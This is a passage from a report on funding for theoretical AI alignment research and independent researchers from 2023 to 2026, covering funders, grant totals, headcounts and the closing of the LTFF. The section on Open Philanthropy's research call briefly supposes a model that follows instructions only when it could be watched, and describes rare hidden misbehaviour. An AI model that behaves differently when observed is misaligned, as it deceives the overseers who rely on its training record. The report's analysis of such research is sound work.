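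Dustin Moskovitz has also begun giving through other channels. In 2026 he became the second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, funding $29.03 million of the $63.13 million it recommended. Tallinn funded the other $34.10 million, almost exactly what he had funded a year earlier, so the growth came from Moskovitz, whose fortune already supports Coefficient. According to Lightcone Commons, Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into its first round, in which funders who like the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving.

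His $29 million was not additional for the field as a whole if he would otherwise have given it through Coefficient. But Coefficient's own commitments were rising steeply at the time, so there is no sign that he took the money from there. For some recipients the question hardly matters, because the evaluators could choose people whom Coefficient's staff would have rejected, and most of the round's core theory money was his.

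### What the money buys in researchers

The LTFF's managers estimated that $1 million pays for roughly ten people to work full-time for a year, at a typical stipend of $100,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.8 million for core theory in 2025, which at that rate would support about 18 theorists for one year or six for three years.

This is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. The managers split their $1 million between people changing careers and established researchers, and they expected the researchers' half to support only two to five people full-time. At $100,000 to $250,000 each, $1.8 million would pay for 7 to 18 person-years. Austin Chen's estimate for Manifund, that $10,000 covers one or two months, gives a higher range of 15 to 30. The number depends heavily on where people live and whether the grant has to cover tax, health insurance, travel and computing.

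All seven recipients got their money through another charity, which may keep a fee. The conversion works even less well for university grants, which may pay for a professor's time, students, equipment and overheads in proportions the funder does not publish.

A funded person-year may also not be an extra person-year of research. John Wentworth and David Lorell might otherwise have found another donor or lived on savings for a while, as some independent researchers do. A grant that replaces one of those sources lets the work continue on better terms, but it does not add a theorist to the field.

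## Did support for theoretical alignment research recover?

Between 2023 and 2026, the new funders gave about $11–12 million to core theory and a similar amount to mixed theory, meaning theory by groups that also do experiments or other work. The figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Funder and year | Core theory | Mixed theory |
|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
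| Survival and Flourishing Fund, second half of 2023 | 0.3 | at least 0.4 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ARIA, first year of theory awards, 2024 | 3.9 to 4.7 | — |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | 0 | up to 1.9 |
| AI Safety Fund, 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Manifund regrantors, 2025 cycle | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alignment Project, 2026 | about 1.8 | about 2.3 |
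| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

The Alignment Project's row covers only the ten theory grants identified earlier, with six valued at the programme's average and the four Canadian ones at C$165,000 each. The programme's other projects probably include more theory. The table also omits the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round of 2023 and ARIA's later spending, so the core total is more likely too low than too high. As counted, it is less than the $15.6 million that one donor gave MIRI in 2021.

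About half of the core theory funding went to mathematicians, computer scientists and economists through ARIA and the Alignment Project. Without ARIA, core theory would have received only $0.3 million in 2024.

Agent foundations had far fewer funders. On a generous count, it received about $3.5 million from 2023 to 2025. More than 90% of that came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, both financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn. The rest came from Vanessa Kosoy's ARIA award and a few Manifund grants. By 2026 Dustin Moskovitz had replaced Tallinn as the dominant donor, two years after Moskovitz's foundation withdrew from MIRI's part of the field.

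### How many theorists there were

Grant totals can grow even if the number of researchers doesn't, so it helps to count researchers too. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) are two editions of a yearly survey on the forum LessWrong. For most lines of research, they estimate the number of full-time researchers and list the funders.

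- The learning-theoretic agenda is Kosoy's work on learning agents, which aims to define what it means for two agents to be aligned.
- Natural abstractions is John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on shared concepts. Suppose one person sees the first thousand flips of a bent coin and another sees the next thousand. Both work out the coin's bias, though they have seen no flips in common. Wentworth and Lorell look for general conditions under which this happens, so that people could find familiar concepts inside an AI.
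- Heuristic explanations are the Alignment Research Center's attempt to predict a neural network's behaviour from its structure instead of from samples of its output.
- Asymptotic guarantees are proofs that a safety method works if it has enough good human data, training time and network capacity. They say little about how much is enough.

| Line of work | 2024: people and funders | 2025: people and funders |
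|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2, Alex Altair's group only; LTFF | no estimate; none listed |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3; EA Funds, Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA | 3; Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AISI, Coefficient Giving |
| Natural abstractions | 1 to 10; EA Funds | 1 to 10; none listed |
| Heuristic explanations | 1 to 10; Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund | 1 to 10; none listed |
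| Asymptotic guarantees | no entry | 5 to 10; UK AISI |

These estimates are very rough. The reviewers, who say they are not specialists in most of the subjects, spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. A range of one to ten is too wide to show whether a group doubled or halved.

The lists of funders are less reliable. The 2025 edition names no funder for natural abstractions, yet that year the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more than $1 million for three of the researchers the edition lists: Wentworth, Lorell and Sam Eisenstat. The 2024 edition gives $55,000 as the public funding for Orthogonal's research programme, but Orthogonal received $713,000 in 2023. The $55,000 equals the Lightspeed tranche that the group did not receive. A commenter on the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), pointed out that Lightspeed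 had never funded the project listed as his.

The estimates are still good enough to show how small the field is. Those for the eight theoretical entries with a figure in 2025 add up to between 14 and 73 people, and some researchers appear in more than one entry. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do the ordinary work of training models to give better answers. *Theory*, a page on the survey's website, lists 65 papers and posts for the nine theoretical entries, out of about 800 links in the whole survey.

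Headcounts also grew little. The learning-theoretic agenda had three people in both years, although it gained two funders and lost only one. The extra money may have made those three people more secure without paying for a fourth. The clearest gain is in research on asymptotic guarantees. The British government's institute employed several of those researchers directly, so the grant totals don't include them.

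### MIRI leaves technical research

Theory also lost its best-known institution. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it no longer expected technical research to solve alignment in time, and that it would concentrate on policy and public communication. By the end of the year, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* called it "a policy org". Some mathematicians who had worked there continued their research. Eisenstat, for example, has received grants in his own name since 2024. But a one-year grant is much less secure than a salaried post at an institution with savings.

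The announcement may have done more harm through its effect on opinion, according to a comment on Wentworth's post *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). MIRI had invented and promoted agent foundations, so when it "essentially declared defeat", many people decided that any similar approach was doomed. The commenter disagreed with them, and thought that any serious approach to alignment would need what agent foundations was trying to achieve.

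MIRI was pessimistic about technical alignment research in general, including experiments on current models. A grantmaker who can't follow the mathematics might reasonably defer to the people who know it best, but MIRI's pessimism is a reason to spend more on policy, not to move money from theory to experiments.

### The theory topics in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, four of them theoretical or conceptual. It marked eight of the 21 as favourites and set a high bar for three.

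| Topic | Priority |
|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure | Favourite |
| Theoretical study of inductive biases | Ordinary |
| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | High bar |
| New approaches to aligning superintelligence | High bar |

The favoured approach is close to the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic explanations. Suppose a model misbehaves only when ten independent internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in ten. The chance of misbehaviour is one in ten billion. A tester who tries a million inputs will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but someone who understands the structure can multiply the ten probabilities. If the conditions instead tend to occur together, multiplying gives far too low an answer, so a useful method must also find those connections, which is much of the difficulty.

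Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead training to one solution when several fit the data equally well. A model that behaved perfectly in training might have learned to follow instructions always, or only when someone could be watching, and its training record would be the same either way. A theory of inductive biases would predict which is more likely.

In the same document, Open Philanthropy argued that most current safety techniques depend on an AI being unable to completely outsmart people, so they may fail for superintelligent systems. Fixing this, it said, seemed to require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of AI behaviour. It compared the goal to the trust engineers have in nuclear power plants and rockets, which is based on tested theories of how they work.

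Its priorities did not match that argument very well, since seven of the eight favourites were mainly experimental. This was partly because the staff favoured areas they knew. Open Philanthropy said the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a ranking of the most important problems. The call also had little room for agent foundations, which would have had to compete under the two headings with a high bar.

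### Is the small budget for theory a mistake?

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme, gave PIBBSS $25,000 and defended theoretical research as a kind of insurance in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). He expected much of the group's basic research to fail, but thought it might prove critical if early AI systems turned out to be no help with alignment, if AI abilities jumped suddenly, or if there was more time than he expected. He also thought the main funders had moved towards applied work, which AI companies and MATS already covered.

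To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose there is a 70% chance that experiments can solve alignment and a 30% chance that it needs a theoretical advance.

- Experiments already receive $100 million. Another $1 million would raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points if experiments are what is needed.
- Theory receives $3 million. Another $1 million would raise the chance by 0.5 points if theory is what is needed.

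An extra million dollars adds 0.07 points if it goes to experiments and 0.15 if it goes to theory, after weighting by the 70% and 30% probabilities. Theory is the better use of the money, even though it is less likely to be needed, because so few people work on it. Experiments would be the better use if a million dollars of theory added less than about 0.23 points before weighting. Kidd's case for theory as insurance therefore depends on theorists making some headway in the time available.

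*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that progress in alignment probably will too. It criticises the Alignment Research Center's theoretical programme on these grounds, describing it as an attempt to solve alignment through elaborate mathematical proofs. The objection is stronger if powerful AI is only a few years away. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that basic research often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques, but thought there might be enough time.

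Defenders of theoretical research usually reply that experiments may mislead once people can no longer check an AI's answers. This is a sound argument, but it does not make theory any more likely to succeed.

Some of the most useful criticism came from people who run theory programmes. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, replied to Kidd that after two years she was not entirely happy with its research. She had seen many appealing theoretical ideas lead nowhere because no evidence from the world could correct them. She still wanted work that began with theory, but she thought each project needed a way to make testable predictions.

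Her example was a project by Adam Shai and his colleagues. Their mathematics describes what any system must keep track of to predict a sequence produced by a hidden process, and implies that the system's possible states of belief form a particular geometric shape. The group trained a small language model on such sequences and found the predicted shape inside it. The Astera Institute now backs their organisation, Simplex, while many theorists who have no experimental results still depend on annual grants.

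Lucas Teixeira, then PIBBSS's research director, preferred quick feedback from present-day models to long periods of philosophy and mathematics. Adam Scholl, another commenter, asked whether a programme with that preference would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, who didn't depend on immediate results from existing systems. Teixeira thought it would, and that Carnot and Shannon had surely learned from the industries of their day. He also accepted that MIRI's change of direction was a reason for PIBBSS to host some research he would not have chosen himself.

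In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth illustrated his complaint about what happens to researchers with two imagined newcomers on short grants. Alice works on the Alignment Research Center's guarded diamond problem. After a few months she correctly sees that she has made no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on AI debate and gets some small results. These may do nothing for the main problem, but they persuade him to continue and funders to keep paying him. The field can therefore fill with researchers like Bob even if nobody is dishonest or foolish.

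He added that many people avoid the hardest part of a problem as soon as they notice it, then justify working on something easier. He proposed recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community separate from the rest of the field.

A later reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth criticised was sensible, since researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS. Another reviewer found the diagnosis insightful but thought that researchers with good taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without attacking the whole problem directly.

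Wentworth argued from a story rather than data, assumed his central claim, and received grants for the kind of work he defended. He also allowed that the easy problems might be the right ones. But there is independent evidence that grantmakers favour work they can judge. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of topics reflected this preference, and Kidd said that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts.

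The remaining disagreement is about whether theorists can make progress in time, and nobody has a good way to measure this in advance. A very small budget is hard to defend under that uncertainty, because it limits how much anyone can learn about whether theory works. The experience of PIBBSS suggests giving additional funding to theorists who can say what observation would prove them wrong.

### Theory funding in 2026

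Lightcone Infrastructure set up the Corrigibility Research Fund to support research on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and help people find its flaws. The fund's manager, Max Harms, is an alignment researcher, so he could judge technical proposals that a generalist might reject. More than 100 people applied to the first round, asking for about $2.5 million, and the fund announced eight grants worth $132,000.

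Six of the eight grants, worth $92,000 in total, went to benchmarks, training experiments, games and a small pilot study. The other two were $20,000 each. One pays Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu to spend eight weeks defining corrigibility mathematically. The other went to Principled Agents, a new group led by Rubi Hudson that studies how to give AI systems incentives to prefer reversible actions. Core theory received $20,000, or $40,000 if the Principled Agents grant is counted.

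In Corrigibility Research Fund's *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026), Harms listed philosophical work and mathematical formalisation among the promising directions that almost nobody had proposed. This supports the grantmakers who say they lack good theory proposals to fund. It also fits Wentworth's account, in which people like Alice have already left. Grant size probably mattered too, since Harms had suggested a limit of $35,000, which is too little for a theorist who needs a year's salary.

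The fund also gives prizes for finished research, and had awarded $75,000 by the end of September. With a prize, the funder does not have to guess whether a researcher will complete a proof, but the researcher needs other income while working on it.

ILIAD, which organises a conference for alignment theorists, accepts funding applications with no deadline. People outside the usual academic paths can apply, and ILIAD may offer advice or collaborators as well as money. An earlier request for theoretical research on neural networks is no longer on its page. According to Manifund, ILIAD does not publish the size of its grants, so its contribution can't be added to the total.

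Lightcone Commons may matter more. It expected to grant about $45 million in its first round. Its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on agent foundations. They can follow the arguments in a theory proposal, though MIRI's pessimism suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may prefer to fund other work. The platform had not published its grants by 1 November.

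Coefficient Giving made much larger commitments, including $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is setting up. Just after Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, Nichols (2026) reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* that Tsimerman was joining OpenAI. He called AI safety the most important issue of the time and said the best place to work on it was inside a machine learning laboratory.

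About six weeks later he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, of which he is co-founder and scientific director. It will publish without waiting for academic peer review, to get ideas out as quickly as possible, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026). If its research turns out to be core theory, this grant alone nearly equals the total of the first table's core column. It would also continue the pattern of ARIA and the Alignment Project, in which new money for theory goes to mathematicians with established academic reputations.

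The other commitment was $160 million for Resolution, the organisation that absorbed Timaeus. If Resolution keeps combining mathematics and experiments, as Timaeus did, the whole grant counts as mixed theory and is more than ten times everything else in that column. The main donor has therefore returned to theory on a large scale, but through groups that also run experiments or have famous leaders.

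### What changes when AI can prove theorems

The objection that theory takes too long is weaker now that AI systems can prove research-level theorems. If an AI can find a proof in a few days that would take a mathematician a year, a theoretical programme might produce results before powerful AI arrives. A grant would also fund more research, because it could pay for one theorist and a large amount of computing instead of several theorists.

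The benefit depends on how far a programme has got. The Alignment Research Center has reduced part of its work to a precise conjecture, which is roughly that if a computation has a property that would be an astonishing coincidence in a random one, the property has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly. An AI could try to prove or refute this today. A refutation would also be useful, because it would show that the center's method can't work in general.

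Agent foundations has fewer such statements. Altair called one of his essays *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. Much of the work is finding the right definitions, and proofs can't show whether a definition is right, just as they can't show whether ARIA's specifications are right. The 2015 solution to the off-switch problem satisfied its equation but gave the agent no reason to keep the button working. People noticed this by thinking about what they had wanted from the button.

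AI speeds up experiments as well as proofs, so the balance between experimental and theoretical research may not change in overall budgets. Within theory, though, as AI makes proofs easier to produce, people who can tell a good definition from a bad one become more valuable, and they have the least secure funding.

Wang and Liu's project is a small trial of this division of labour. They plan to check their proofs about corrigibility in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. Readers such as Harms would still have to judge whether their definition describes corrigibility. Harms liked the proposal but was unsure that they would make progress.

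## Did support for independent researchers recover?

Until 2025 the main donor for researchers without an employer was the LTFF, which took applications all year round.

### What the LTFF gave

Bergal and colleagues report that between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund recommended $13.0 million and paid 327 grants averaging $37,000, or about 245 a year. It accepted 37% of applications, and its median response time was 29 days.

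Those 16 months were a peak, accounting for about 40% of all the grants the LTFF made in its nine years. It had made only 34 grants in the second half of 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*, 2021). Applications then rose from about 35 to 90 a month in early 2023, just as money became scarce. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, and by the new standard it would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. By July 2023 it had $993,000 in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold the weakest 40% of the grants that still met the standard.

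Some applicants did not know about the hold. One commented on the forum version of the Long-Term Future Fund's (2023) report that he had applied at the end of April and had heard nothing since. Another commenter had just spoken to an applicant who had not known about the hold and now suspected that it explained the fund's silence.

According to Manifund, the LTFF gave around $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made 20 grants worth $1.2 million. The public database shows another 13 in the first half of 2026, worth $0.69 million, though a chart from EA Funds, the programme that ran the LTFF, has higher figures.

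### Why the LTFF closed

The fund closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left, three times what it had given in 2025. Its managers no longer wanted to run it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the lead manager, Caleb Parikh, gave his reasons and warned that the other managers might not share all of them.

Parikh wrote that the LTFF had been one of few funders in AI safety in 2017, but that by 2026 others were making many grants for technical research and career changes. He and his colleagues worked part-time and had other projects that seemed more useful, such as Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons. He did not want to go full-time because he thought full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they judge.

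His last reason matters most for independent researchers. The grants he was most excited about were often the ones that created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. They included grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he limited what he would consider to suit the charity. He thought this trade-off was reasonable for the charity, but he did not want to make it himself. If he is right, a funder that wants to pay individuals also needs a legal structure that makes such grants routine.

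About $2.8 million of the remaining money was for existing applicants, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin runs full-time. Parikh advises the fund and hopes anyone will still be able to apply at any time without an introduction.

The new fund is open to individuals, but its founders care most about new organisations. EA Funds expects people who have grown rich from AI to give a great deal of money, and thinks the field has too few organisations that could spend it. Whether someone tries to start one often depends on a first grant of $25,000. Grants will typically be below $150,000. The seed money would cover a year's salary for about nine researchers at $100,000 each.

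It is too early to judge the fund. By 1 November it had not published any grants, and Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, says on its *Effective Altruism Funds* page that it has not yet evaluated the fund. The stated response time is six to eight weeks, with a warning that answers are currently taking longer.

### Looking for a year's salary in 2025

Suppose Nadia, a mathematician, left a postdoc to study what it means for an agent to have a goal. She has published a few respected papers, has no employer, and wants $100,000 to continue for a year. On 1 January 2025 she has four months of savings left.

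| Route | Can she apply? | Time to a decision | How the money arrives | Chance of a second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | Yes, at any time | 29 days (median, 2022–23) | Directly | Fair before 2025, then poor |
| Manifund | Yes, by posting a proposal | Days, once a regrantor agrees | Directly, within about a week | Depends on finding a regrantor with money left |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Through a charity | Weeks for a Speculation Grant, about five months for the main round (2026) | Through a fiscal sponsor | Uncertain, since evaluators change |
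| Open Philanthropy career funding | Only if the year counts as a transition | About six weeks (2026 target) | No sponsor needed | Poor, since it pays for one-off steps |
| AI Safety Fund | Only for work on frontier models | Nearly eleven months | After December 2025 | None, since it has no new call |
| Alignment Project | Only with a host organisation | About six months from launch | Monthly in arrears, through the host | None in 2026 |

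The time for a Speculation Grant is a guess, since it depends on one person's decision.

Several other sources of funding were closed. Lightspeed Grants had ended, ARIA had awarded its theory grants the year before, and Schmidt Sciences considered proposals only when it had a call open. FAR AI used $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give grants to independent researchers, but according to its *Grantmaking* page, it had too few staff to consider anyone not nominated by established experts.

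Open Philanthropy's route for individuals, *Career development and transition funding*, is a poor fit for Nadia. It offered support for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study, periods of exploration and other one-off ways of building a career. Nadia already has a career, and although she could call the year a transition, she would be asking for money to keep doing the same work. Open Philanthropy also ran a larger research call that spring, but it set a high bar for subjects like hers.

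Her savings run out at the end of April. The Alignment Project opens three months later, and the AI Safety Fund announces its grants in December, so her remaining options are the LTFF, Manifund and a Speculation Grant.

None of the three is likely to pay for the whole year. The average LTFF grant in 2025 was about $58,000. The largest grant that Manifund's regrantors gave to a lone theorist in that cycle, which began only in April, was $40,000 to Thane Ruthenis. If Nadia got both amounts, she could nearly reach her target with about $98,000. She would then have to start applying again within months, because answers can take that long.

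Nadia's $100,000 for the year is also worth less than an employee's salary of the same amount. Habryka, who was an LTFF manager, estimated that a self-employed person should receive 20% to 40% more than an employee to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that estimate, $100,000 is equivalent to a salary of about $71,000 to $83,000.

Before the money ran short, an established researcher could expect more reliable support. The LTFF gave Alex Turner, who studied why AI systems might seek power, a grant every year from 2020 to 2022, and in 2023 approved $220,000 for a full year. In the same period, it gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years, while MIRI paid the other half. She had received a similar sum in 2020. The fund didn't employ either of them permanently, but it knew their work and funded them repeatedly.

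### Working alone or in an organisation

When researchers describe short runways (the time their money will last), they mostly talk about what the uncertainty makes them do. Ruthenis was looking for other donors soon after his Manifund grant, and Robert Long would have been applying for jobs without his. The people who now run EA Funds acknowledge that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job that does less good.

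Some of the hardship could come from working independently on grants, in which case more grants would only prolong it. An LTFF manager conceded in 2024 that being a grantee was often a poor experience, and thought that beginners probably gained a lot from the mentors and structure of a training programme. Employees also have colleagues who read their drafts and notice when a project has stalled.

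Colleagues can also help funders judge a researcher's work. Habryka, who evaluated Kosoy's grant, wrote that he had engaged relatively little with her central research programme and had found nobody else who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied on references and on her contributions to other discussions. Someone working alone on difficult mathematics therefore has to find a donor who will trust other people's opinions, and do so again at each renewal.

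The best argument for paying individuals is that they can pursue work that nobody would hire them to do. Habryka, for example, disagreed strongly with most of Turner's research directions and had expected little from them. But Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that showed he was at least partly wrong. A research director with the same doubts would probably have asked Turner to work on something else.

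The LTFF's managers added that AI companies pay for a large share of technical safety research, and that people who hope to work at one may hesitate to criticise it. This is a good reason to fund research outside the companies, though a university or non-profit can provide that independence just as well as a personal grant can.

The case for joining an organisation is therefore strong for a newcomer, but for Nadia it depends on whether any organisation would employ her to do the work she wants to do. MIRI gave up technical research in 2024, few universities hire in her field, and the British institute recruits theorists for its own agenda. A small group such as Dovetail or CORAL may be the best option for people like her, since it provides colleagues and lets researchers choose their own problems. But someone has to found and run the group, and many theorists don't want to do either.

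### Lightcone Commons

Habryka designed Lightcone Commons to remove several of the obstacles that Nadia faced, and described the plan in the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*. Individuals can apply, and the platform acts as fiscal sponsor for those whose work counts as charitable. Others can still receive money from donors who can pay them in other ways. The form has four required sections, and applicants can keep editing their answers after submitting them, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. The platform also imports applications from the LTFF, Manifund and others, so one application may reach many donors.

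Suppose one donor would give Nadia up to $100,000 and a second would give her up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round, and the second pays the remaining $50,000 alone. She does not need to persuade both donors. As in the S-process, one enthusiastic evaluator may be enough.

Habryka does not require every evaluator to look at every application, or anyone to evaluate each one in depth. An evaluator who knows agent foundations can concentrate on applications in that field, which helps Nadia. But an applicant with an unusual subject that none of the evaluators knows could get little more than a screening.

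Applicants to the first round were promised decisions about two months after the deadline and money within a month after that. Nadia's savings would last those three months, but not through a second application if she were refused. Invited grantors have budgets to make immediate grants in urgent cases. If a grantor gives Nadia $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to her refills the grantor's budget. Habryka hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get part of their money within one or two weeks.

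By mid-November, the first round's grants were settled, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*. The round was expected to total $45 million, more than the LTFF gave in its lifetime (just under $35 million), but the money went to companies and established charities as well as individuals. Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, announced that it got $275,000.

A smaller round gives a better idea of demand for such money. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, the round offered $5,000 to $50,000 for projects that reduce risks from AI, and individuals could apply without a legal entity. It received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the round's $1 million covered only 33, or about 6% of applicants. The LTFF had accepted 37% at its peak.

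### BlueDot's grants

BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient Giving backs, now makes more grants to individuals than any other funder. As of 1 November 2026 it had awarded 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, all but 27 of them in 2026.

The number of grants is high because most of them are tiny. BlueDot's rapid grants, which averaged about $3,000, made up 93% of the grants but only 38% of the money. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports that the first 77 went mostly to its course participants and facilitators, and that most paid for computing or access to AI models, typically a few hundred dollars each.

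BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* has since become more generous. It now offers up to $20,000 and covers living costs and work already under way. The application takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. BlueDot still favours people from its courses and active members of the safety community. The maximum grant would support Nadia for about ten weeks.

BlueDot's larger grants, called *Career Transition Grants*, could cover a whole year. They range from $20,000 to $200,000, and BlueDot decides on applications in about two weeks. They pay for a full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity, which may lead to "a sustained independent contribution" instead of a job. Grantees send weekly progress updates and return any unspent money if they find a full-time job during the grant.

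An independent theorist who is new to alignment could qualify, but one who has worked on it for five years is a poor fit because she has no transition to make. Weekly updates also suit someone testing a new career better than someone who may go months without a result, although BlueDot accepts that plans will change.

Coefficient Giving began evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot in May 2026, and in September it passed its career programme to BlueDot with a grant to support it. This probably makes decisions faster, but people who want to enter the field now have one fewer separate funder to apply to. Coefficient, which the LTFF spent 2023 trying to depend less on, also supplied more than a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised.

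By late November, BlueDot had awarded about $11.9 million, including 11 grants for journalists and writers and 19 for new projects and organisations.

### Newcomers and established researchers

No funder publishes a count of independent researchers, so the number of grants serves as a proxy. The last column of the table shows how long an average grant would support one person at $100,000 a year.

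| Programme and period | Grants | Average | Time it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $37,000 | 4½ months |
| Lightspeed Grants to individuals, 2023 | 47 | $63,000 | 7½ months |
| LTFF, 2025 | 20 | $58,000 | 7 months |
| Manifund regrantors, April 2025 to June 2026 | 146 | $14,000 | 7 weeks |
| BlueDot rapid grants, to November 2026 | 1,181 | $3,000 | 11 days |
| BlueDot career transition grants, to November 2026 | 95 | $59,000 | 7 months |

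Some LTFF and Manifund grants went to organisations, and one person may have received several. Even so, it is fairly clear that individuals had much less support in 2025 than in 2022, and that many more of them received some support in 2026. BlueDot's 95 career grants, most made within six months, are already worth nearly five times what the LTFF gave in 2025.

The LTFF paid for both career changes and continued research but did not publish the split. If the money was divided evenly, as its managers assumed for illustration, the fund would have given established researchers and their projects about $4.6 million a year in 2022 and early 2023, and $0.6 million in 2025. BlueDot has more than replaced the money for career changes, but its grants do little to replace the money for continued research.

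A few well-known theorists did better than before. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a total of $1.28 million for Sam Eisenstat, John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor, more than the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave its 20 grantees combined that year.

The Corrigibility Research Fund's prizes may help people between these groups. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced awards to about two dozen researchers, deliberately passing over famous ones, including Wentworth, in favour of people who had not yet "made it". The largest award he described was $14,000 to Rubi Hudson for a method of building goals that accept correction. The awards averaged about $3,000 a person.

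The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, which backs individuals at any career stage, may suit Nadia better. The investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to it over three to seven years in September 2026. Applicants send a proposal of one to three pages and should hear within 21 days whether the fund wants to talk to them. Its listed subjects include loss of control over AI, but it has not published the size of its grants, and most grantees it has named so far are organisations.
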